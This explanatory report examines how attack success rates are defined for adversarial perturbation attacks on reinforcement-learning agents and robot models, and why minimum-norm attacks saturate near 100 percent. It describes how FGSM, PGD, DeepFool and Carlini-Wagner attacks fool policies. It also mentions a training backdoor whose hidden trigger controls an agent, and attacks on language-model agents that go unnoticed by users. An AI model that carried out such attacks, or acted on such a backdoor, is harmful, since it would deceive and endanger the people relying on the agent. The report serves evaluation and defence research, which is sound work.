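# Attack Success Rate for Adversarial Attacks on Sequential Decision-Making Agents, and Why It Saturates Near 100 Percent

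## Agents, episodes and the two kinds of perturbation attack

An adversarial attack on a machine-learning system is a deliberate change to its input that makes it act wrongly, usually a change too small for a person to notice. Most early work on these attacks was on image classifiers, which take one picture and return one label. The same methods also work on agents, which are programs that make a long series of decisions in an environment such as a video game, a simulated walking body or a robot's workspace. Researchers commonly measure an attack by its attack success rate (ASR), the fraction of attempts that meet a stated success criterion. An attack on a classifier succeeds if it changes the label. Because an agent acts many times during a task, success can mean changing its action at one step or making it fail the whole task. Some attacks on agents succeed so close to 100 percent of the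 time that researchers can no longer use ASR to tell which is better.

### An agent playing Pong

Pong is an Atari table tennis game. The agent controls the right paddle and the computer controls the left, according to the Farama Foundation's *Pong*, the documentation page for the version that researchers use. At each time step the agent receives an observation, here a picture of the screen, and chooses one of six actions: do nothing, fire, right, left, right with fire, or left with fire.

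An agent's policy, written π, is the rule that turns observations into actions. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network trained by trial and error to collect as much reward as possible. A deterministic policy always returns the action with the highest score, while a stochastic policy gives each action a probability and samples one according to those probabilities.

The raw Pong screen is a colour image of 210 by 160 pixels. The network doesn't need that much detail, so researchers usually shrink the image to 84 by 84 pixels and convert it to greyscale. A single picture doesn't show which way the ball is moving, so the network commonly receives the last four pictures together. Its input is then 4 × 84 × 84 = 28,224 numbers, each between 0 (black) and 1 (white).

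An episode is one run of the agent in its environment, from a starting state to termination. In Pong, an episode is a full game. According to *Modern Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2019), the agent gets a reward of +1 for each round it wins and −1 for each round it loses, and the game ends when one side has won 21 rounds, so a game lasts between 21 and 41 rounds. The return is the total reward in the episode. An agent that wins 21 to 15 has a return of +6, and one that loses 9 to 21 has −12. Returns range from −21 to +21, and *R3L* (2024), a paper on reusing parts of one trained agent in another, notes that +21 means winning without conceding a point.

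Many papers define return with a discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight by multiplying the reward at step t by γ^t. Discounting matters mainly in training. Without discounting, the return in Pong is the difference between the two final scores.

Pong gives a reward only at the end of each round, which lasts many steps. A wrong movement while the ball is moving away may do no harm, because the paddle has time to recover, but the same movement just before the ball arrives can lose the point. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) note more generally in *Enhancing Security in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that an attack on an agent may need several steps before its effect shows, which makes it harder to evaluate than an attack on a single prediction.

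### Changing what the agent observes

An observation perturbation is a small vector δ that the attacker adds to the observation x before it reaches the policy, so that the policy receives x + δ. This changes what the agent observes but not the state of the game. So a perturbation at one step affects the rest of the episode only if it changes the policy's decision at that step, as Schott, Delas and colleagues (2024) note in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning Through Adversarial Attacks and Training*. Attackers can also tamper with the agent's actions or the environment's physics, but observation perturbations are among the most studied attacks on agents and are the ones that came directly from work on images.

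The size of δ is its distortion, and researchers measure it with a norm. Three norms are in wide use. Take a perturbation of four pixels:

δ = (0.3, 0, −0.4, 0)

- The L0 norm counts the entries that differ from zero. Here it is 2.
- The L2 norm is ordinary straight-line length, the square root of the sum of squares. Here it is √(0.09 + 0.16) = 0.5.
- The L∞ ("L-infinity") norm is the largest single change, ignoring its sign. Here it is 0.4.

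The norms can rank the same two perturbations differently. Suppose an attacker shifts all 28,224 numbers of a Pong observation by 0.001. The L∞ norm is 0.001, the L0 norm is 28,224, and the L2 norm is 0.001 × √28,224 = 0.168. If the attacker instead changes a single number by 0.168, the L2 norm is the same, but the L0 norm is 1 and the L∞ norm is 168 times larger. A distortion figure therefore means little without the name of the norm. Carlini and Wagner (2016) built attacks for all three norms in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, and they argue that none matches human perception perfectly.

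L∞ limits on image perturbations have a natural unit, one brightness level. Digital images often store each pixel in 8 bits, which gives 256 levels, and *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) points out that such images discard any detail finer than 1/255 of the brightness range. Papers therefore often write L∞ limits as fractions such as 8/255, which lets each pixel move by up to eight levels. A shift of 0.001 is about a quarter of a level and would vanish if the attacker saved the perturbed picture as an ordinary image file.

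### What the attacker wants and knows

An untargeted attack aims for any change in the output, while a targeted attack aims for one output the attacker chose in advance. If a Pong agent's policy favours "right", an untargeted attack succeeds when the agent takes any of the other five actions, but a targeted attack might require "left". Targeted attacks are harder, and they can also be used to carry out untargeted ones. Carlini and Wagner note that an attacker can run a targeted attack once against every wrong answer and keep the result with the least distortion, which in Pong means five runs per observation.

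An attacker's goal can also extend beyond an agent's next action. Schott and colleagues distinguish attacks that change the policy's immediate output from attacks that minimise the reward of the whole episode or steer the agent into a chosen state, such as a crash.

White-box access means that the attacker knows the network's architecture and all its weights, and so can compute gradients. A gradient shows, for every input number at once, whether raising it slightly would increase or decrease a given quantity. An attacker with black-box access lacks this knowledge. They can instead send the policy many trial inputs and watch the outputs, which Schott and colleagues estimate takes hundreds to thousands of queries for each perturbed observation. They can also train a substitute network on the same task, attack that, and rely on the perturbation to transfer to the original network.

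### Two optimisation problems

With the norm and the goal settled, the attacker still faces a choice about what to hold fixed. Write f for the network, and D for a measure of how far its output on the perturbed input has moved from its output on the original. A fixed-budget attack does the most damage it can within a set budget ε, the largest distortion the attacker may use:

maximise D(f(x), f(x + δ)) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

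A minimum-norm attack searches for the smallest distortion that meets the success criterion:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to f(x + δ) giving a different output from f(x)

The two problems swap objective and constraint. In the fixed-budget problem, the attacker limits the distortion to ε and tries to do as much damage as possible. The attack can fail because no harmful perturbation exists within ε or because the method doesn't find one. In the minimum-norm problem, the attacker looks for the smallest distortion that changes the output. The distortion can be as large as a valid image allows, so a competent attack succeeds almost every time.

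Two fixed-budget methods and two minimum-norm methods recur throughout the literature on agents.

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, computes the gradient of the network's loss once and then moves every input number by ε in whichever direction raises the loss. The perturbation is δ = ε · sign(∇J), where J is the loss. FGSM works because many tiny changes add up. If a linear score has n inputs with weights of average size m, shifting each input by ε in the right direction moves the score by εmn, while the L∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε however large n becomes.

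Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step many times with a smaller step size, and after each step it moves the perturbation back into the allowed set if it has left. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around single images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. They took this as evidence that other attacks using only gradients were unlikely to do much better.

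*DeepFool* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the network as linear near the current input, steps to the nearest point where the label would change under that approximation, and repeats until the real label changes. For a linear two-class classifier f(x) = w·x + b, a single step gives the smallest perturbation that reaches the decision boundary, with L2 length |f(x)|/‖w‖. For a neural network, the method is greedy and is not guaranteed to find the smallest perturbation.

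The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the sum ‖δ‖ + c·g(x + δ), where the penalty g is zero or below exactly when the network gives the output the attacker wants. The constant c sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distortion ‖δ‖, and a binary search finds the smallest c that produces a successful attack.

The amount of computation needed varies widely between attacks. The figures below are Schott and colleagues' rough estimates for one observation. A pass means either running the network forwards or computing a gradient backwards through it.

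| Attack | Kind | Norm in its original form | Approximate cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | fixed-budget | L∞ | one forward and one backward pass |
| PGD | fixed-budget | L∞ | tens to hundreds of passes |
| DeepFool | minimum-norm | L2 | tens to hundreds of passes |
| Carlini-Wagner | minimum-norm | versions for L0, L2 and L∞ | thousands to tens of thousands of passes |

The slower methods use their extra passes to find smaller perturbations. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues set FGSM's ε to the smallest value that fooled a network on 90 percent of its test images, then compared the distortion with DeepFool's. FGSM needed about five times as much distortion on one network for handwritten digits, and more than ten times as much on two large networks for photographs. On some datasets, FGSM could not fool the network on every image even with a very large ε. The slower methods are practical against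 a classifier, but an attacker targeting an agent must repeat the computation at every perturbed step, so a Carlini-Wagner attack on 1,000 steps of a game takes millions of passes.

### From classifiers to policies

A policy that maps a picture to one of six actions has the same form as a classifier with six labels, and researchers began to exploit this similarity in 2017. Schott and colleagues credit Behzadan and Munir with showing that year that deep Q-networks (DQN), a standard kind of game-playing agent, are vulnerable to adversarial attacks. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) then applied FGSM to agents trained with DQN and two other algorithms to play Pong and three other Atari games.

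Applying FGSM to game-playing agents required two adjustments. FGSM needs a correct label to push the network away from, and a game screen has none. Huang and colleagues assumed that the trained agent plays well and used its own highest-weighted action as the label. The second adjustment was for DQNs. A DQN outputs a Q-value for each action, which estimates the return that will follow, and always takes the action with the largest Q-value. This hard choice gives a gradient of zero for almost every input, so they used a softmax function to turn the Q-values into probabilities when computing the perturbation. The agent remained deterministic during play.

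In many cases an L∞ budget of 0.001 cut the agent's average return by half or more. Huang and colleagues also tried a budget on the L1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, scaled to match. A Pong observation has 28,224 values, so this budget is about 28, enough to turn 28 black values fully white. In one example the optimal perturbation within this budget painted a fake ball below the real one, and the agent missed the real ball and lost the point. Perturbations computed on a different policy, without access to the target's weights, did less damage but still lowered returns in most games.

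FGSM is a fixed-budget attack, and it carries over to policies with little change. The minimum-norm problem needs a new constraint, because a stochastic policy outputs a probability for each action and has no single label to flip. Schott and colleagues replace "the label changes" with a threshold on how far the action distribution moves:

minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to D(π(x), π(x + δ)) ≥ τ

Here π(x) is the distribution over actions given observation x, and D is a divergence, a measure of the difference between two distributions. A common choice for D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which sums p·ln(p/q) over the actions, where p is an action's original probability and q is its probability after the perturbation. Schott and colleagues write ε for both the threshold and the budget, so this report uses τ for the threshold.

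The choice of τ matters a good deal because the divergence can be large when the agent's action stays the same and small when it changes. Suppose a simplified Pong policy assigns probabilities of 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10 to up, down and still, and a perturbation changes these to 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The divergence is about 0.097, but "up" is still the most probable action. Now suppose the probabilities start at 0.50, 0.49 and 0.01, and a perturbation swaps the first two. "Down" becomes the most probable action, but the divergence is only 0.0002. With τ = 0.05, only the first perturbation counts as a success, even though only the second changes what the agent does if it always plays its most probable action.

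Neither form of the constraint includes reward. An attacker who turns "right" into "right with fire" changes the action without changing how the paddle moves, and could do so repeatedly in a game that the agent wins.

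## How attack success is counted over an episode

Suppose an attacker changes a Pong agent's action a hundred times in one game and the agent still wins. Some researchers would count a hundred successes and others one failure. Li, Pan and Cambria (2022), in *Deep-Attack over the Deep Reinforcement Learning*, wrote that there is "no clear definition of what constitutes a successful attack" on such agents. They distinguished short-term success, in which the agent immediately takes a wrong action, from long-term success, in which the attack ruins the task.

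### Counting steps

The simplest step-level definition counts changed actions:

changed-action ASR = (perturbed steps at which the action changes) / (all perturbed steps)

To check whether an attack changed an action, the researcher gives the policy both the true and the perturbed observation from the same step and compares the two actions. Comparing with a separate, unattacked game doesn't work, because after the first changed action the agent soon sees different screens in the two games.

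Li and colleagues use this count for DQN agents, which are deterministic. With a stochastic policy, the count can include action changes that the attack didn't cause. For example, if a policy plays up, down and still with probabilities 0.70, 0.20 and 0.10, two actions sampled from the same observation differ with probability 1 − (0.49 + 0.04 + 0.01) = 0.46. A perturbation with no effect would therefore score 46 percent. Researchers can avoid this by comparing the most probable actions instead of sampled ones.

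The count for targeted attacks is stricter:

targeted-action ASR = (perturbed steps at which the agent takes the attacker's chosen action) / (all perturbed steps)

*ACADIA* (Ali, Al Ameedi and colleagues, 2022), which introduces a family of fast gradient attacks on agents, reports both kinds of rate. It defines an attempt as one attack at one time step. Its attacks run at every step, so the number of attempts equals the length of the episode. This let the paper compare ways of computing a perturbation without giving some methods the benefit of better timing.

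Ali and colleagues define untargeted success slightly differently from a change of action. They count an attempt as a failure if the agent still takes an action that maximises its reward. Under a strict reading, a harmless swap such as "right with fire" for "right" in Pong would be a failure. But researchers rarely know which action is best, so Ali and colleagues use the action the agent would have chosen without the attack as the one the attack must steer it away from. In practice, their count is therefore close to the changed-action count.

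In their targeted tests, Ali and colleagues choose the target action at random at every step. Pong has six actions, so about one time in six the target is the action the agent would have taken anyway, and an attack with no effect would score about 17 percent. Some of the weakest targeted attacks in their Pong results score 16 or 17 percent while the agent still wins almost every point, which is consistent with those attacks having no effect.

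Neither count works for an agent whose actions are continuous. A simulated walking body receives one number for each joint, and almost any perturbation changes at least the last decimal place of one of them. Ali and colleagues therefore set a threshold λ on the mean absolute error (MAE), the average difference between two actions across all their components:

untargeted success: MAE(original action, action under attack) > λ

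targeted success: MAE(target action, action under attack) < λ

They use λ = 0.1 for a simulated walker because they consider differences of this size enough to take the agent far from its best action.

The rule averages over joints, so a large error in one joint may not count as a success. Suppose a walker has six joints, each of which accepts a torque between −1 and 1. Shifting only one torque by 0.5 gives an MAE of 0.083, which counts as a failure even if the walker's knee gives way. An attack that shifts all six torques by 0.11 counts as a success, even if the gait hardly changes.

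The threshold also makes untargeted success far easier than targeted success. Actions within an MAE of 0.1 of zero torque on every joint fill only about one part in 15,000 of the action space. A random action would therefore almost always be an untargeted success if the original action were zero torque, but would succeed only about once in 15,000 tries if zero torque were the target. Ali and colleagues left targeted attacks on the walker for future work because most methods could not produce a randomly chosen action precisely enough.

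### Steps that matter and steps that don't

These step-level rates all exclude steps that the attacker did not perturb. Li and colleagues therefore also report the attack frequency, and they use three cases from Pong to show why it is needed.

| Case | Step-level ASR | Attack frequency | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 56% | −9.38 |
| 2 | 100% | 15% | −8.69 |
| 3 | 98% | 4% | −11.44 |

Multiplying the two percentages gives the share of all steps at which the attacker changed the action, which is 56 percent, 15 percent and about 4 percent in the three cases. The agent did worst in the case with the fewest changed actions, which also had the lowest ASR.

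The timing of a perturbation can explain results like these. *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Lin, Hong and colleagues, 2017) shows a game of Pong in which a small perturbation at step 84, when the ball is close to the paddle, makes the agent miss, while one at step 25 has no effect on the reward. The paper measures an attack's success by how much it reduces the agent's reward.

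Loss of reward is an amount, but a success rate requires a yes or no for each attempt. Researchers who want a rate that reflects the outcome usually count episodes instead.

### Counting episodes

The most common episode-level definition in robot studies counts failed tasks:

task-failure ASR = (attacked episodes in which the agent fails its task) / (all attacked episodes) = 1 − (success rate under attack)

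Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) use this definition in *Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics*. They place a patterned patch in a robot's view to attack vision-language-action (VLA) models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. Their simulated tasks come from LIBERO, a benchmark in which each task has its own test of success. Yan, Xie and colleagues (2025) use the same formula and benchmark in *When Alignment Fails*. They call the result a failure rate and add that it can also be read as an attack success rate.

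Two studies that use the same formula and benchmark can still count the same episode differently, because an episode also fails when time runs out and their time limits may differ. Wang and colleagues allow between 220 and 520 steps, depending on the group of tasks, while Yan and colleagues allow up to 200. If a robot under attack needs 300 steps to finish one of the longest tasks, the attack counts as a success under the shorter limit but not under the longer one.

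Wang and colleagues also report a normalised ASR that gives partial credit for delay. A failed episode scores 1. An episode that the robot completes scores

(T_attack − T_benign) / (T_max + 1 − T_benign)

where T_attack and T_benign are the numbers of steps the robot needs with and without the attack, and T_max is the time limit. The score is zero if the attack doesn't slow the robot down. If the robot needs 100 steps normally and 160 under attack, with a limit of 220, the episode scores 60/121, or about 0.50. The average of these scores can never be lower than the plain ASR, and it can be much higher: for one attack on the longest tasks, the plain rate was 12.0 percent and the normalised one 73.3 percent. The normalised figure measures disruption and is no longer the fraction of attempts that worked.

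Task failure doesn't distinguish between a robot that drops a cup and one that throws it at someone. An attacker with a specific aim needs a stricter definition. Lin and colleagues gave an early one for what they call the enchanting attack, which tries to lead an agent into a state that the attacker chose in advance:

state-reaching ASR = (trials that end within a set distance of the target state) / (all trials)

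To plan the attack, the attacker samples 2,000 sequences of future actions and uses a video-prediction model to forecast the screen each would lead to. They keep the 400 sequences that end closest to the target, sample new ones around them, and repeat this a few times. They then use a Carlini-Wagner attack to make the agent take the first action of the best sequence. They plan again from each new game state, so a single failed perturbation does not necessarily ruin the attempt.

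Lin and colleagues used random play to set the attack's targets, which avoided choosing convenient ones by hand. They let the agent play up to some point, saved the game, played H random actions, and recorded the resulting screen as the target. They then restored the saved game and started the attack. A trial succeeded if the agent's screen after H steps was within a normalised Euclidean distance of 1 from the target. They used ten starting points spread over an average episode and values of H from 1 to 120.

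The success rate was above 70 percent for horizons under 40 steps in three of five Atari games. It was lower in Seaquest and ChopperCommand, where enemies appear at random and the video model's forecasts were less accurate. The lower rate in those two games was therefore at least partly due to planning errors, which a better perturbation method would not have fixed.

Unlike a whole episode, a trial covers only H steps, and its target is always within reach because random play has just reached it. Both differences affect the rate. At H = 1, the agent may land close enough to the target without any attack, since consecutive Atari screens are so similar. Running the same trials without perturbations would show how often that happens.

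Bai, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *RAT*, ask for a completed task instead of a particular screen. Their attacker trains a network to perturb the observations of a simulated robot arm so that the arm carries out a behaviour the attacker prefers. The attacker expresses this preference by comparing pairs of short clips, although in the experiments a script made the comparisons in place of a person. An episode counts as a success if the relevant object ends up close enough to the attacker's goal position:

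attacker's-task ASR = (episodes in which the object ends within a set distance of the attacker's goal) / (all attacked episodes)

In Bai and colleagues' manipulation scenario, the attacker tries to make the arm grasp objects far from its intended target, with a tolerance of 5 centimetres. In their opposite-behaviour scenario, the attacker tries to make the arm do the reverse of what it learned, such as closing a window it was trained to open, with a tolerance of 2 to 7 centimetres depending on the task. On the Drawer Open task, RAT's success rate, averaged over 30 episodes, was 97.5 percent in the manipulation scenario and 85.5 percent in the opposite-behaviour scenario.

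An older method, SA-RL, reached 100 percent on Drawer Open in the manipulation scenario when it had access to the true reward for the attacker's task. In the opposite-behaviour scenario it reached only 1.1 percent. RAT's lead over SA-RL therefore depends heavily on the attacker's goal, and the difference between RAT's 97.5 percent and SA-RL's 100 percent is weak evidence of which is stronger. Bai and colleagues' other experiments with RAT on the same manipulation task gave 97.0 and 99.1 percent, so a gap of two points is within the variation between runs.

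Random noise scored zero on Drawer Open in both scenarios. The attacker's-task definition is useful in this respect, because an arm is very unlikely to complete the attacker's task by accident. Noise could easily make the arm fail its own task, which the task-failure definition would count as a success. When the two tasks are incompatible, an agent that completes the attacker's task always fails its own, so the attacker's-task ASR cannot be higher than the task-failure ASR.

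An attack's episode-level success rate can be lower or higher than its step-level rate. If each targeted attempt succeeds independently with probability 0.98, and the attacker needs 40 successes in a row with no chance to recover from a miss, the whole sequence succeeds with probability 0.98^40, or about 45 percent. The episode-level rate can be higher when one wrong action is enough to ruin the task, as when a robot carries a full glass. If the task takes 20 actions and the attack changes each one independently with probability 0.1, it ruins 1 − 0.9^20, or about 88 percent, of episodes.

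### One experiment, four success rates

The effect of these choices is clearest on a fixed set of data. Suppose a researcher runs ten episodes of 100 steps each and perturbs 20 steps in each episode. Of the 200 attempts, 196 change the agent's action, and the agent fails its task in four episodes. When the researcher runs the same ten episodes clean, meaning without an attack, the agent fails only one, which is among those four.

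| Rate | Successes | Divided by | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per attempt | 196 changed actions | 200 perturbed steps | 98% |
| Per step | 196 changed actions | 1,000 steps | 19.6% |
| Per episode | 4 failed episodes | 10 episodes | 40% |
| Per episode that succeeds when clean | 3 failed episodes | 9 episodes | 33% |

A paper could report any of these as the attack success rate. The 98 percent figure correctly measures how reliably the attack changes an action. But a reader who sees only this figure doesn't know that the attacker didn't attack 800 of the steps, or that most of the changed actions didn't stop the agent from completing the episode. The agent completed six episodes under attack, which contained 120 attempts. Only four attempts failed in the whole experiment, so at least 116 of the 196 changed actions occurred in episodes the agent completed.

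The 19.6 percent includes the unperturbed steps, so it mostly reflects how often the attacker chose to act. With 20 perturbed steps in every 100, it could not have been higher than 20 percent. It would be a poor way to compare an attacker who perturbs only some steps with one who perturbs every step, since the first could score lower even if its perturbations succeeded more often.

The 40 percent figure is the share of tasks that failed under attack, including one episode that the agent would have failed anyway. The 33 percent figure excludes that episode.

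The four rates also differ in how much evidence supports them. A standard 95 percent confidence interval (the Wilson interval) for 4 out of 10 is about 17 to 69 percent. For 196 out of 200, it is about 95 to 99 percent. That looks far more precise, but the calculation assumes that the 200 attempts are independent. They come from only ten episodes, and attempts within an episode are not independent because consecutive screens are similar and the same policy reacts to all of them.

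When episodes differ in length, pooling all the attempts can give a different success rate from averaging the rates of the separate episodes. Suppose an attack changes 5 of 10 actions in a short episode and all 190 in a long one. Pooling gives 195/200, or 97.5 percent, while averaging the two rates gives 75 percent. Pooling gives more weight to long episodes, so an episode that the attack ends early contributes less to the result.

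### Episodes that fail without an attack

The correction that turned 40 percent into 33 percent matters most when the agent often fails without an attack. Wang and colleagues tested a printed patch on a real robot arm, with 50 trials per task in each condition. The patch reduced the robot's success rate from 72 to 12 percent at putting a bottle into a pot, and from 58 to 8 percent at moving a toy tiger between two bowls. Under the task-failure definition, the patch's attack success rates are 88 and 92 percent. An attack with no effect would score 28 and 42 percent, because the robot failed that often without the patch.

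The cleanest correction uses pairs of runs. The researcher runs every starting state once without the attack and once with it, and then counts only the states from which the agent succeeded when clean:

corrected ASR = (episodes that succeed clean and fail under attack) / (episodes that succeed clean)

This is straightforward in a simulator, which can restore a starting state exactly. It is harder with a physical robot, because nobody can put a bottle back in precisely the same place under the same light. Researchers who know only the two overall success rates can compute a relative drop instead:

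relative drop = 1 − (success rate under attack) / (clean success rate)

For the robot arm, this gives 83 percent for the bottle and 86 percent for the tiger. Subtraction reverses the order, giving drops of 60 and 50 percentage points. It tends to give the attack a higher score on tasks the robot does well without interference, because the drop can't be larger than the robot's original success rate.

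In the ten-episode example the relative drop is 1 − 60/90, or 33 percent, the same as the corrected ASR. The two agree because the episode that failed without the attack also failed under it. If that episode had succeeded under attack and a different one had failed in its place, the attack would have ruined four of the nine clean successes, or 44 percent, but the relative drop would still have been 33 percent. The relative drop is therefore a lower bound on the corrected ASR.

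Pairing does not solve the problem if the agent's clean failures are random. Suppose an agent fails one time in ten from every starting state because its policy or its environment is partly random. If the researcher keeps only the states where it succeeded once, it will still fail about 10 percent of the time when rerun from those states with no attack. The researcher then has to use the same random numbers in both runs, or repeat the clean runs from the selected states and report how often they fail.

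Filtering can also leave few episodes to measure. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of how misleading written text can distract household robots, starts with 1,199 episodes and keeps only the 59 in which the outcome can be attributed to the attack. The robot picked up the wrong object in 40 of those, which gives an ASR of 67.8 percent. Dividing the same 40 by all 1,199 would give 3.3 percent. The higher figure better estimates the attack's effect when the robot is competent enough for the attack to matter, but it describes only about one episode in twenty. Those episodes are also likely to be easier than average, because the robot got further in them.

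Yan and colleagues do not correct their failure rates for failures that would have happened without the attack. They note that their robot model completes fewer tasks outside LIBERO's spatial group, which is one reason they used only that group to study how an instruction's wording affects the attack. They run five trials per task, so one failure unrelated to the attack raises a task's failure rate by 20 percentage points.

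### Usage in 2025 and 2026

Since Li and colleagues made their complaint, researchers have moved closer to a common definition of attack success in one area, attacks on VLA models. Wang and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both define it as one minus the task success rate, though their time limits differ. In other areas, researchers still use the term for different measurements, and some avoid it altogether.

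*Sharpening the Spear* (2025) measures attacks on self-driving agents by the collision rate, the average number of attacks, and a weighted combination of the two called attack efficiency. It also reports a collision rate of 0 to 2 percent without an attack, which is so low that correcting for it would hardly change the results. A collision is also a more specific outcome than task failure, because a car that stops at the roadside fails to arrive without crashing.

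*Beware Untrusted Simulators* (2026) defines ASR in terms of a target action. It studies backdoor attacks, in which the attacker tampers with an agent's training so that a hidden trigger later controls its behaviour. On three simulated control tasks, the attack's ASR was between 99.5 and 100 percent for a target action that sets every control to −1. The paper also reports the agent's ordinary return, because a backdoor that hurt normal performance would be easy to notice. This ASR measures control over the agent's actions, so it cannot be compared directly with a task-failure rate.

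For language-model agents, *SkillSafetyBench* (2026) gives two rates. One covers all cases, and the other covers only cases in which the agent completed its original task:

task-success-conditional ASR = (cases in which both the attack and the task succeed) / (cases in which the task succeeds)

This rate resembles the correction for clean failures, but it selects cases by their outcome under attack rather than their outcome without one. It measures how often an attacker achieves their goal while the user still receives the finished work and may see nothing wrong. Under the definition robotics researchers use, in which the attack succeeds only if the task fails, this rate would always be zero.

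## Why minimum-norm attacks reach 100 percent

The main loop of DeepFool, the minimum-norm attack of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues, ends only when the network's label changes, so a run that finishes has succeeded. *Smooth Adversarial Examples* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) puts DeepFool in a family of attacks that always succeed, sometimes with large distortion, and evaluates them by their average distortion. We can therefore predict a success rate near 100 percent for these attacks before running an experiment.

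### Success rate as a distribution of distances

Suppose a researcher attacks N observations. For observation i, let d_i be the distortion at which the attack first succeeds, with d_i = ∞ if it never does. An attacker with budget ε succeeds on observation i when d_i ≤ ε, so

ASR(ε) = (number of observations with d_i ≤ ε) / N

This is the cumulative distribution function of the distances. *AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony et al., 2024) uses the same formula to compare 102 implementations of attacks on image classifiers. When success means a changed action, the function starts at zero because an unperturbed observation leaves the action unchanged. It then rises by 1/N at each observation's distance and never falls.

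In a hypothetical example, two attacks perturb the same ten observations. Attack A first succeeds at L2 distances of 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.5 and 3.0. Attack B needs three times the distance on every observation.

| Budget ε | ASR of attack A | ASR of attack B |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 0% |
| 1.0 | 80% | 30% |
| 3.0 | 100% | 80% |
| No budget | 100% | 100% |

Attack A is better on all ten observations, but a reader who sees only the last row can't tell. That row is the limit of ASR(ε) as ε grows:

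ASR(∞) = (number of observations with finite d_i) / N

The limit is 1 whenever the solver finds a successful perturbation, however large, for every observation. It depends only on whether each distance is finite, not on its size.

Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026) point out in *Adversarial Frontiers* that the distance a solver finds is only an upper bound on the true minimum. The measured success rate at any given budget is therefore at or below what a perfect attack would achieve, and a better solver moves the curve towards smaller distortions. If the better and worse solvers both succeed on every observation, both curves reach 100 percent at a large enough budget, so the limit doesn't show the improvement.

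### Attacks that tie at 100 percent

Real attacks tie in the same way as A and B. *Walking on the Edge* (Zhang, Avrithis and colleagues, 2019) ran several attacks on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet, a standard image collection. It allowed each attack 100 gradient computations per run and measured the L2 distortion after rounding the pixels to valid values. For the fixed-budget attacks, it tried several budgets and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each photograph.

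| Attack | ASR without a budget | Mean L2 distortion | ASR within a budget of 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Iterated FGSM | 100% | 4.90 | 0% |
| PGD, L2 version | 100% | 1.85 | 0% |
| Carlini-Wagner | 100% | 1.70 | 0% |
| DDN | 100% | 0.43 | 97% |
| Boundary projection | 100% | 0.28 | 100% |

DDN enlarges the perturbation after a failure and shrinks it after a success. Boundary projection, which the paper introduces, first crosses the decision boundary and then moves along it to reduce the distortion. Mean distortion differs by a factor of more than 17 among attacks with the same success rate.

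The table does not rank all five methods fairly. Iterated FGSM limits the L∞ norm, so an L2 measurement puts it at a disadvantage. The Carlini-Wagner attack usually needs many more than 100 iterations to find small perturbations, as the researchers acknowledge.

*On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), a guide to testing defences, recommends reporting distortion instead of success rate for attacks without a budget, because their success rate should always be 100 percent. It suggests using the mean or median to summarise distortion in one number. Researchers who want a success rate can choose a threshold, state it, and count every larger perturbation as a failure. *RLGPA* (2026), a paper on attacks that change few pixels, reports both success rate and distortion. In one set of targeted attacks, its method succeeded on 59 percent of images within the stated limit, with a median L0 distance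 of 24.5 and a 90th percentile of 67.

### When the rate falls short of 100 percent

If an untargeted attacker with a perfect solver can turn any valid observation into any other, the limit of the success rate against a deterministic policy is 100 percent, unless the policy takes the same action on every valid observation. In that case the limit is zero, because no perturbation can change the action. Otherwise, for any observation x there is a valid observation x′ that leads to a different action. The perturbation x′ − x therefore succeeds, so the minimum distance is finite for every x.

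This argument also sets an upper limit on the distances. The L2 norm of a change to a Pong observation can't exceed √28,224 = 168, which would require changing every value by the full range from black to white. The real limit is usually much lower. Suppose the ball covers two pixels in each of the four stacked pictures, and the agent moves left or right depending on where the ball is. Erasing the ball and painting it elsewhere changes 16 values by at most 1 each, an L2 distance of at most 4.

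Many researchers would not accept such a large change as an attack. *Real-time Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (2021) rules out swapping one video frame for another because a defender could easily detect it. But when the success rate is measured with no limit on perturbation size, such swaps count as successes.

A success rate between zero and 100 percent therefore means the attacker was restricted, the solver failed on some observations, or adding the perturbation it found would not produce a valid image. For example, an attacker who can alter only one corner of the screen may change the agent's action on some observations but not others.

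A targeted attack succeeds only if the agent takes a specified action. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (2021) adapts the Carlini-Wagner attack to agents by minimising the distance to a target action other than the agent's best one. The success rate then can't exceed the fraction of attempts whose target the policy would choose on at least one valid observation. For example, a trained Pong policy might never choose "fire" because other actions always score higher. If the attacker picks a target at random from the five actions the agent did not choose, a fifth of the targets will be "fire", so the success rate can't exceed 80 percent. Stochastic policies can have a similar limit. If success requires the action distribution to move by at least τ and no valid observation moves it that far, even a perfect solver will fail.

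Solvers also fail when they run out of iterations. In the *Walking on the Edge* tests, the L2 version of PGD succeeded on 63 percent of the ImageNet photographs with 20 gradient computations per run and on all of them with 100. DDN went from 82 to 100 percent on handwritten digits with the same increase, so in both tests successful perturbations existed for the images missed with 20 computations.

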